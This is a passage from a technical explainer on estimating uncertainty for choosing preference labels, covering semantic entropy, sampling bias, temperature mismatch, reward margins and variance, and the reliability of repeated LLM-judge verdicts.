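The method also requires a lot of sampling. In the version that combines entropy with a second criterion, Muldrew and colleagues rank 8,192 Reddit posts by entropy in each round to choose 128 pairs of summaries to label. At eight samples per post, that is 65,536 generated summaries per round, or 512 per label.

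### Grouping responses by meaning

The four-response policy might be less undecided than 1.213 nats suggests. If the first two responses are paraphrases of each other, it has three distinct things to say, with probabilities 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy over such groups the semantic entropy:

$$H_{\mathrm{sem}}(\pi \mid x) = -\sum_{c} \pi(c \mid x)\ln \pi(c \mid x), \qquad \pi(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} \pi(y \mid x)$$

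Here $c$ is a group of responses that share a meaning. The semantic entropy of the example is 0.736 nats. The other 0.477 nats come from the choice between the two paraphrases.

Kuhn and colleagues form the groups with a second, smaller language model that classifies whether one text entails another. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. The question is included because "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

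Each group then needs a probability, and the formulas for this step vary. Kuhn and colleagues' printed estimator averages $-\ln \pi(c \mid x)$ over the groups found, and they describe it as unbiased. If each group counts once, it can be unbiased only when the groups are equally probable. In the example, with all three groups present, it gives 1.48 nats, about twice the true value. Counting a group once for every sample that falls into it would remove this error. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead rescale the groups' estimated probabilities to add up to one and weight each group by its probability. They also propose a discrete version that uses only the share of samples in each group, so it works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

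Grouping clearly helps entropy predict wrong answers to factual questions. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy without grouping. The answers averaged 96 characters, or about a sentence.

Even at that length, the right grouping depends on what the reader wants to know. In one example, the question was when a television service launched, and the sampled answers were either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty that probably didn't matter.

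Longer responses make many claims, so two responses will often agree on some and differ on others. Two-way entailment then fails for almost every pair. If each of the eight samples ends up in its own group, the discrete estimate is $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats. Every prompt where this happens gets the same estimate, so the estimate can't rank those prompts.

For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim could answer, the original model answered every question three more times, and the entropy over the answers became the score for that claim. Regenerating whole sentences hadn't worked, because one sample would describe the person's family and the next their profession.

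It is hard to see how this would extend to poems about autumn, which don't consist of claims.

Another approach replaces the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. One such measure, EigV, treats the samples as points in a network, weights each link by the probability that one sample entails the other, and calculates an effective number of groups from the network's eigenvalues. When the samples fall into cleanly separated groups, the result equals the number of groups. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, all of which have answers that can be checked, and found that EigV and a close relative did best overall.

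In preference learning, even perfect grouping by meaning can hide differences that matter. The plain explanation of why the sky is blue and the one that repeats "wavelength" may make exactly the same claims. A perfect classifier would then put them in one group, and the semantic entropy would be zero, even though the person labelling them responds to the difference between them. Entropy over exact wordings would capture that difference, but it also counts variations that nobody cares about.

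### The effect of length

Log probabilities add up over tokens, so long responses tend to have high entropy. If one prompt draws 200-token responses with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, and another draws 20-token responses at 1 nat per token, the totals are 100 and 20 nats. The first prompt ranks far higher, even though the policy is more certain per token. A developer who selects prompts by total entropy may therefore be selecting for long answers. Muldrew and colleagues sum the log probabilities without dividing by length, so their score has this bias wherever response lengths differ.

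Length normalisation divides each response's log probability by its number of tokens before averaging. The two prompts then score 0.5 and 1, and their order reverses. Malinin and Gales do this to compare sequences of different lengths. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it amounts to assuming a response's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. The assumption may be wrong, since a long answer is sometimes more uncertain than a short one.

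Normalisation also makes the score sensitive to padding. Suppose a policy answers "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, so the entropy of its one-token answer is 0.693 nats. If it always adds the same nine-token sentence, the entropy stays at 0.693 because the added tokens are certain, but the normalised score falls to 0.069. A policy that wraps every answer in stock phrases would therefore look more certain than one that answers directly, even if both gave each answer with the same probability.

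In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, normalisation mattered a great deal on a dataset with both short and longer answers, but made no difference on one where nearly all answers were a few words long. Prompts in preference data may call for one line or a page, so the choice of whether to normalise could easily determine which prompts get labelled. Comparing only prompts whose responses have similar lengths avoids this choice.

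### What eight samples miss

An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of being absent from eight independent samples. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 29 samples.

How much damage this does depends on the estimator. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so that its true entropy is 0.325 nats. The table gives the estimate from eight samples, first by averaging log probabilities and then from the observed frequencies alone:

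| Times the rarer response appears | Chance | Estimate from log probabilities | Estimate from frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0.105 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.380 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.655 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.929 | 0.662 |

Over many repetitions, the log-probability estimates average exactly 0.325, because the rarer response's high surprisal offsets the times it doesn't appear. But any single estimate can be far off, and active learning makes this worse by selecting the prompts with the highest scores. Among a thousand prompts with this distribution, the top-ranked ones would be those where the rare response happened to appear most often.

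The frequency estimates average 0.253 nats, which is 22% too low, and more repetitions don't reduce this bias. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the same bias for discrete semantic entropy in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their ten-sample estimates, for five models on four sets of questions, were on average lower than a reference value calculated from 100 samples and the models' probabilities. On biomedical questions with several acceptable answers, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats.

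Ecologists have the same trouble when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings, and their corrections apply here too. The simplest is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of samples whose group appears only once to estimate the total probability of all unseen groups. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, calls this total the missing mass. Suppose ten responses fall into groups of six, two, one and one. Two of the ten are alone in their groups, so the estimated missing mass is 0.2. The uncorrected entropy is 1.09 nats. The Chao–Shen correction scales the observed frequencies down by 20% and gives more weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily miss, which raises the estimate to 1.42 nats.

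McCabe and colleagues combine this approach with EigV. Their version had the lowest error in all twenty combinations of model and dataset, and the uncorrected estimate had the highest. On the biomedical questions, their version still had a typical error of 0.8 to 0.9 nats. The plain Good–Turing correction also fails when every response is in its own group, as tends to happen with long, open-ended responses, because the estimated missing mass is then 1.

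*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) also reports underestimation for long responses. The estimated entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's step-by-step answers to exam questions kept rising as the number of samples went from 4 to 64, which the paper attributes to the small samples missing improbable responses. As the table shows, a plain average of surprisals has no such downward bias, though most individual estimates will be low when a few rare responses account for much of the entropy. The steady rise must therefore be partly chance or come from some other feature of the calculation. Either way, a handful of samples may not give a stable estimate for long responses.

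Developers who can see the full distribution over next tokens have a better estimator, also from Malinin and Gales. At each position in a sampled response, it adds the entropy of the next-token distribution instead of the surprisal of the sampled token. Both estimators converge to the same value, but this one is usually less noisy. If the four responses in the first example were single tokens, it would give the exact answer, 1.213 nats, from one sample, while the plain estimator would give 0.693, 1.386 or 2.079.

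### The probability of unobserved responses

*On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) proposes using the missing probability itself as the uncertainty score. When the token probabilities are available, one can calculate it by subtracting the total probability of the distinct sampled responses from 1, instead of estimating it from counts.

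The calculation is easy to get wrong. In their example, the question is where to find St Peter's Basilica, and the samples contain "vatican" and "vatican city". The model gives "vatican" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, then ends the response with probability 0.6 or continues with "city" with probability 0.4. The two complete responses therefore have probabilities 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for all other responses. If the calculation leaves out the token that marks the end of the response, "vatican" gets 0.8, which is the probability of any response that starts with that word. The two probabilities then add up to 1.12, which leaves −0.12 for all other responses. Length normalisation makes the error larger, because it changes the value for "vatican city" to $\sqrt{0.32} = 0.57$ and raises the total to 1.37.

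Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested both versions on 500 trivia questions with falcon-40b-instruct, a 40-billion-parameter model. The correctly calculated missing probability predicted wrong answers about as well as predictive entropy, even with a single sample. The version with length normalisation and no end token was the worst method at every sample size and got much worse as the number of samples grew.

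With one sample, the score is 1 minus the probability of that response. This works, which is encouraging, but it depends on the answers being short. A response of 20 tokens at 1 nat each has a probability of about two in a billion, so the missing probability would still be almost 1 after sampling eight different ones. It would also be almost 1 for every other prompt that calls for more than a few words. The score also doesn't measure how the probability is divided among the sampled responses, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge.

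### Sampling at one temperature and scoring at another

The Monte Carlo estimate is correct only if the samples and the log probabilities come from the same distribution. The sampling temperature can cause a mismatch. To sample at temperature $T$, the software divides the model's raw scores for the next token by $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, while a lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely.

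Call the distribution at the sampling temperature $q$ and the model's unmodified distribution $p$. Averaging $-\ln p$ over samples from $q$ estimates the cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

This exceeds the entropy of $q$ unless the two distributions are identical, and it can be above or below the entropy of $p$. Suppose the four responses of the first example are single tokens, and compare that prompt with another for which the policy has three equally likely one-token responses:

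| Probabilities at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at 0.7 | Sampled at 0.7, scored at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.213 | 1.054 | 1.082 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

For the first prompt, the mismatched estimate equals neither entropy. The mismatched estimates also put the two prompts in the opposite order from their entropies at temperature 1. In longer responses, the temperature affects every token, so the discrepancies accumulate.

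Muldrew and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 during training. Their formula uses the same distribution for sampling and scoring, which would require calculating the log probabilities at 0.7 too, but they don't state what temperature they used for this. A mismatch is likely unless someone takes care to avoid it, because systems such as vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically return log probabilities for temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025). If Muldrew and colleagues used such values, they ranked prompts by a cross-entropy rather than an entropy.

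The remedy is to sample at temperature 1, or to divide the raw scores by the sampling temperature before calculating the log probabilities. Other common sampling settings need the same care. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set of tokens that reaches a chosen total probability. Ou and colleagues note that these methods draw from modified or truncated distributions. Taking more samples will not produce responses outside the truncated set.

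A mismatched or low-temperature score may still be useful. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy best predicted wrong answers to trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to reveal alternatives but still fairly accurate. However, they chose that temperature by checking how well the score predicted errors, and a developer choosing preference labels has no list of right answers to check against.

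With matching temperatures and enough samples, the estimate converges to the spread of one policy's output distribution for one prompt, over either wordings or meanings. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and Ou and colleagues attribute it to token probabilities and decoding, not to uncertainty about the model's parameters. The formula includes neither preference labels nor alternative settings of the weights, so only experiments can establish whether the spread also reveals missing knowledge.

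## Reward differences between sampled responses

The entropy of a policy's samples depends on how probable they are, not on which of them people like. Scoring the samples with a reward model adds that information. For two responses to the same prompt, the obvious measure is the reward margin, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. For a group of $G$ responses with average reward $\bar r$, it is the variance of the rewards:

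$$s_r^2(x) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(r(x,y_i) - \bar r\big)^2$$

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance over every response the policy might give, and point out that it equals half the average squared margin between two independent samples. The formula estimates this variance from $G$ samples. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 5. The six pairs have margins of 1, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1, and their squares average 6.67. The group variance is half of that, 3.33.

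Both measures depend on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the margins and quadruples the variance, but leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on the same scale before comparing their variances.

### Margins without a reward model

A developer who trains with DPO can use the difference between two implicit rewards, or implicit margin:

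$$\hat m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

This margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log odds between the two responses since training began. For the two explanations of why the sky is blue, training multiplied the odds in favour of the plain one by 40, so the margin is $0.1 \ln 40 = 0.37$.

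Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit margin is zero, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*. Selecting pairs by implicit margin is therefore arbitrary in the first round of active learning. This fits what Muldrew and colleagues found, which was no discernible difference between their selection methods after the first 128 labels.

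Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy. This reward is $\beta$ times the average log probability per token. Its margins are non-zero from the start, but before preference training they show only which response is more probable per token.

At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the implicit margin equals the margin of the reward model used to train the policy. In practice the two can differ a lot. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on selecting preference data, reports a weak correlation between implicit margins and those from an external reward model.

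### Spread is not disagreement

A margin compares two responses under one reward model. Ensemble disagreement compares several reward models on one pair of responses. Suppose three reward models score three pairs:

| Pair | Margins | Average margin | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 88%, 88%, 88% | 0 |
| B | 2, 0, −2 | 0 | 88%, 50%, 12% | 0.22 |
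| C | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 |

The two responses in pair A have very different rewards, and the models agree completely. Pairs B and C both have an average margin of zero, but the models disagree about B, as with the two proofs, and agree about C, as with the two poems.

A developer with only the first model gets margins of 2, 2 and 0, and can't distinguish A from B. With only the second model, the margins are 2, 0 and 0, and the developer can't distinguish B from C. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because it only estimates the spread of one model's rewards more precisely. *RewardUQ* therefore classes margin-based methods, including that of Muldrew and colleagues, as measuring uncertainty about the preference without modelling uncertainty about the reward.

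### Should developers label small margins or large ones?

Classical uncertainty sampling labels the pairs with the smallest absolute margins, where the prediction is closest to 50%. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the intuition that labels for near-ties are informative because these pairs are the most ambiguous. Muldrew and colleagues instead label the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins, hoping that some of the model's confident predictions are wrong.

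Both rules can appeal to the weight that a label gets in DPO's update, which is the probability that the policy gave to the wrong ranking. Take a pair for which the policy favours one response by a margin of $m \ge 0$. If the label agrees with the policy, its weight is $\sigma(-m)$, and if it disagrees, its weight is $\sigma(m)$. Let $q$ be the chance that it disagrees. Before anyone buys the label, its expected weight is

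$$\mathbb{E}[w] = (1-q)\,\sigma(-m) + q\,\sigma(m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\big(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

At a margin of zero, the weight is 0.5 whatever the label. At any other margin, the expected weight is above 0.5 only if the label disagrees with the policy more than half the time.

| Margin | Weight if the label agrees | Weight if it disagrees | Expected weight, calibrated policy | Expected weight, policy right half the time |
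|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

If the policy is calibrated, small margins produce much larger updates on average than large ones. The margin doesn't affect the average update if the policy's preferences are no better than guesses. Muldrew and colleagues argue that their rule produces substantial updates early in training, when the policy is still often wrong. But large margins would produce larger updates on average only if the policy were wrong more often than right.

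There is a better argument for large margins. A label that agrees with the policy pushes the margin up, and a label that disagrees pushes it down, so some of the updates cancel. The average push is

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-m) - q\,\sigma(m) = (1-q) - \sigma(m)$$

The average push from a label is the actual chance that the favoured response wins, minus the chance that the policy predicts. Suppose the margin is 2, so the policy predicts a chance of 0.88, but people prefer the favoured response only half the time. The average push is then −0.38, so labels will steadily correct the policy's overconfidence. Large-margin labels can therefore be valuable even where the policy is wrong no more than half the time, if it is overconfident.

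Choosing pairs with small margins wastes labels on ties. If the policy gives both the poems and the proofs a margin of zero, each label has a weight of 0.5. Correct labels for the proofs all push the policy in the same direction, but readers split evenly over the poems, so the updates from their labels cancel on average.

Labelling pairs with large margins wastes labels on what the policy has already learned. At a margin of 4, about 28 labels that agree with the policy have the same total weight as one label at a margin of zero. Mistaken labels also do more damage at large margins. If the policy ranks every pair at a margin of 4 correctly and the labeller mislabels 5% of them, the mistaken labels carry about 74% of the total weight, compared with 5% at a margin of zero.

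Huang and colleagues describe a pair, from a dataset labelled by a reward model, in which the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 while the policy's implicit margin favoured the correct answer by 5.5. To avoid choosing such pairs, they rank pairs by the absolute margin from the reward model minus the absolute implicit margin. The score is high when the reward model separates the two responses clearly and the policy doesn't. The faulty pair scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs chosen this way than on pairs chosen by the signed difference. However, the score requires a separate reward model and inherits the errors in that model's margins.

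Muldrew and colleagues have some evidence that selecting for large margins finds confident mistakes. They compared the policy's implicit predictions with GPT-4's labels and found many confidently wrong predictions in the batches chosen this way. They also report higher win rates with this selection than with random selection. Their combined method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, on the hypothesis that the policy's implicit predictions are more often wrong there. If so, this step raises $q$, as a large-margin rule requires.

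The choice is easier for pairs that already have labels, because the developer knows which ones the policy gets wrong. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select the pairs with the smallest implicit reward margin of the winning response over the losing one. They present these as boundary cases and argue that the DPO weight is greatest at a margin of zero. That is true only if no margins are negative, because the weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin falls below zero. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so a pair with a margin of −4 comes before one with a margin of zero. If the dataset contains pairs that the policy confidently gets wrong, this rule selects them first, which is what Muldrew and colleagues hoped to achieve by selecting large margins.

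DPO also multiplies the weight by the gradient of the difference between the two responses' log probabilities. The size of that gradient varies from pair to pair, and neither rule accounts for this.

### Using the margin and the uncertainty together

Zhao and Jun keep the margin but add a separate estimate of how uncertain it is. Let $D$ be the half-width of a confidence interval around the estimated margin. They label the pair with the highest value of

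$$D(x,y_1,y_2) - |\hat m(x,y_1,y_2)|$$

This is positive only if the interval contains zero, which means that the order of the two responses is still in doubt. With some invented numbers:

| Estimated margin | Half-width | Half-width minus margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule that labels the pair with the widest interval would choose the top row, although the order of that pair is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would choose the bottom row, which has the smallest margin but a precise estimate. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the middle row. They compute $D$ from the embeddings of the responses and the pairs labelled so far, much as the last-layer Laplace approximation does. The extra information therefore comes from the labelled data, not from the samples themselves.

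They also prove that the difference in the number of labels needed can be large. Suppose the reward has $d$ independent features, and each pair tests one of them. One pair has a true margin of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have margins of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, labelling the pair with the widest interval takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to get every pair's order right, while their rule takes about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 features and a smallest margin of 0.1, the first rule needs about 10,000 labels and theirs needs about 200.

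In the paper's experiment on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, small-margin sampling lagged behind the paper's rule early on but eventually came close to it. This would be expected if margins estimated from few labels are unreliable. The theory assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that no pair is an exact tie. The rule can also use many labels on near-ties. Resolving a true margin of 0.01 would take on the order of 10,000 labels, even though a policy that got that pair wrong would lose almost no reward.

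### Why policy entropy depends on more than the reward

A low entropy might seem to indicate that a policy has learned a clear preference. The KL-regularised objective shows why this doesn't follow. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by rewriting the objective for a single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

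The term $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the log odds between two responses are

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

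Suppose a prompt has two possible responses whose rewards differ by 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer the better one only 55% of the time. The optimal policy can still choose it almost always or less than a quarter of the time:

| Better response's probability under the reference policy | $\beta$ | Its probability under the optimal policy | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
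| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Every row has the same rewards and the same uncertainty about what people prefer. Only the reference policy and $\beta$ differ, yet the entropy varies more than sixfold. Training can also raise the entropy. When the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats, and the optimal policy's entropy is higher at both values of $\beta$.

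For any number of responses, taking the average of $-\ln \pi^*$ gives

$$H(\pi^*) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} + \ln Z$$

The entropy is approximately $\ln K - \mathrm{Var}(r)/(2\beta^2)$ if the reference policy makes $K$ responses equally likely and their rewards differ by much less than $\beta$. Here $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the rewards over the $K$ responses. Entropy and reward variance then carry the same information, since entropy falls as the variance rises for fixed $K$ and $\beta$. Neither measures whether another reward model would agree with those rewards.

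If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them at every value of $\beta$. This applies to the poems, which are equally good, and to the proofs if the reward model can't distinguish them. In both cases, the choice between the two responses stays as varied as it was before preference training.

The implicit margin removes these effects. In the second row of the table, the policy's log odds are 4 and the reference policy's are 0, so the implicit margin is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. This gives the correct prediction of 55%, while the policy's own probabilities would give 98%.

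A trained policy may be far from the optimal one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the optimal policy exactly, a small $\beta$ pushes the trained policy to concentrate on a few high-reward responses. The trained policy's entropy can then be much lower than the formula predicts.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Group reward variance is still useful in reinforcement learning, because it limits how much a policy can learn from a prompt. The gradient of the expected reward is

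$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is now the expected reward. Subtracting it changes nothing, because $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. If every response has the same reward, the gradient is zero, however high that reward is. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

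$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta\|^2}$$

A small reward variance guarantees a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the variance is large. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, since its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference policy.

Razin and colleagues prove that a small initial gradient doesn't grow quickly when the reward variance is low. The time training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks the responses, because a model can rank them perfectly while giving them almost identical rewards.

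They tested this by training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. One of their trained reward models ranked only 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but had a variance of 0.63. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with this version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did.

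Across the reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because Razin and colleagues deliberately gave a perfectly accurate model low variance. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

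For the first couple of rounds, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect model and could decline. In a separate comparison of public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and there was no matching gain in the true reward. A reward model with high variance can therefore change the policy quickly, but whether that change raises the true reward depends on the model's accuracy.

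A scoring error can create reward variance. In the example from Pan and colleagues, the mistaken reward for the padded response accounts for most of the variance in its group. A developer who selected prompts with high reward variance would favour this prompt. An ensemble might reveal the error if its members disagreed about the padded response, but the spread of one model's rewards would not.

GRPO complicates the use of variance because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Two responses with rewards of 5.0 and 5.1 then get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 10. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also apply to GRPO, but a difference of 0.1, which may just be error in the reward model, can influence the policy as much as a difference of 10.

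## Repeated judgements of the same pair

A developer can also keep the two responses fixed and sample the verdict. Given a prompt, two responses and a judge, the procedure is:

1. Ask the judge which response is better $k/2$ times with $y_1$ shown first and $k/2$ times with $y_2$ shown first.
2. Count the verdicts for $y_1$, whichever position it was in.
3. Divide the count by $k$.

The vote share, $\hat s$, is the fraction of the judge's verdicts that favour $y_1$. If five of eight do, the share is 0.625, and the developer reads it as a 62.5% chance that $y_1$ is the preferred response. The developer needs no labels and no access to the judge's weights, but must assume that the judge is as likely as a person to pick $y_1$.

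### How precise is a vote share?

Suppose each of $k$ verdicts independently favours $y_1$ with probability $s$. The share favouring $y_1$ then has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/k}$. If the judge has no preference ($s = 0.5$), the standard error is 0.18 with eight verdicts, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100. At least six of eight such verdicts will agree 29% of the time.

Developers often report the winning side's share of the votes as the judge's confidence, which biases the estimate upward. If the judge is equally likely to pick either side, the winning side gets 64% of eight votes on average.

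Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of responses from two small OpenAI models at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Verdicts on most pairs were nearly unanimous, but for 28% of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts were in the minority. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the 50-verdict majority 95% of the time on average, but the 15 least stable pairs needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs whose responses were similar in quality, so typical pairs may need fewer verdicts.

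In an early check, Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each label 50 pairs twice, to choose a judge for their active learning experiments. GPT-4 gave the same label both times for over 90% of the pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo for only about 60%, so they used GPT-4. Random labels would agree 50% of the time, and the standard error of the 60% figure is about 7 points with 50 pairs, so the result doesn't rule out that GPT-3.5-turbo was guessing.

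Agreement between repeated votes also can't show that GPT-4 was right. Two votes agree with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is the same for $s = 0.95$ as for $s = 0.05$. A judge that always picks the longer response would be perfectly consistent, even when that response is worse.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

If a judge answers immediately with "A" or "B", the developer can skip sampling and read the probabilities of the two tokens, rescaled to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, each answer's share of the votes for a given order converges to its rescaled probability, so one pass through the model gives the same result as infinitely many votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared verdicts read from token probabilities with verdicts that the same judges generated, and they matched in 97% of judgements.

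Many judges now write out their reasoning first, and then the shortcut fails. Let $z$ be the reasoning. The probability that the judge picks $y_1$ is an average over everything it might have written:

$$s = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(\text{verdict is } y_1 \mid z)\big]$$

Suppose the model samples eight reasoning texts. Five favour $y_1$, and after each of these the verdict token for $y_1$ has a probability of 0.98. The other three go against $y_1$, and the probability after each is 0.02. The average is 0.62, but any single text gives either 0.98 or 0.02, so the token probability after one text provides little more information than a single sampled verdict. Averaging the eight probabilities instead of counting the eight verdicts reduces the sampling variance by only 8%.

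The judge can also state a probability in words, such as a 70% chance that the first response is better. This takes one call, but the judge generates the number as text, so it isn't guaranteed to match any frequency. Stated probabilities can still be a better choice than token probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found an average calibration error of 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities.

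None of the three indicates how much better one response is than the other. Yagubyan's judges also scored each response separately, and the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of ten. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice creates false certainty, but Landesberg's results suggest otherwise. In 3,662 comparisons, the judge had given both responses the same score although the reference ratings differed. When asked to compare them directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. A judge may therefore detect a real difference that is too small to affect its scores, and choose the slightly better response every time.

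### Biases that every vote shares

Let $p^*$ be the chance that a person prefers $y_1$. The expected squared error of the vote share is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s - p^*)^2\big] = (s - p^*)^2 + \frac{s(1-s)}{k}$$

More votes reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged. Position bias can make the first term large. Suppose that, without any effect of order, the judge's log odds in favour of $y_1$ would be −0.5, a 38% chance of winning, and that people also prefer $y_1$ 38% of the time. Suppose also that being shown first adds 1.5 to a response's log odds. If $y_1$ is always shown first, its log odds are 1 and its vote share converges to 73%. Increasing the number of votes from eight to 800 reduces the standard error from 16 points to 1.6, but the bias remains 35 points.

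Showing both orders helps. With $y_1$ second, its log odds are −2 and its share is 12%, so its average share across the two orders is 43%. This is on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. Averaging the log odds instead would recover −0.5 exactly if position adds a constant to the log odds.
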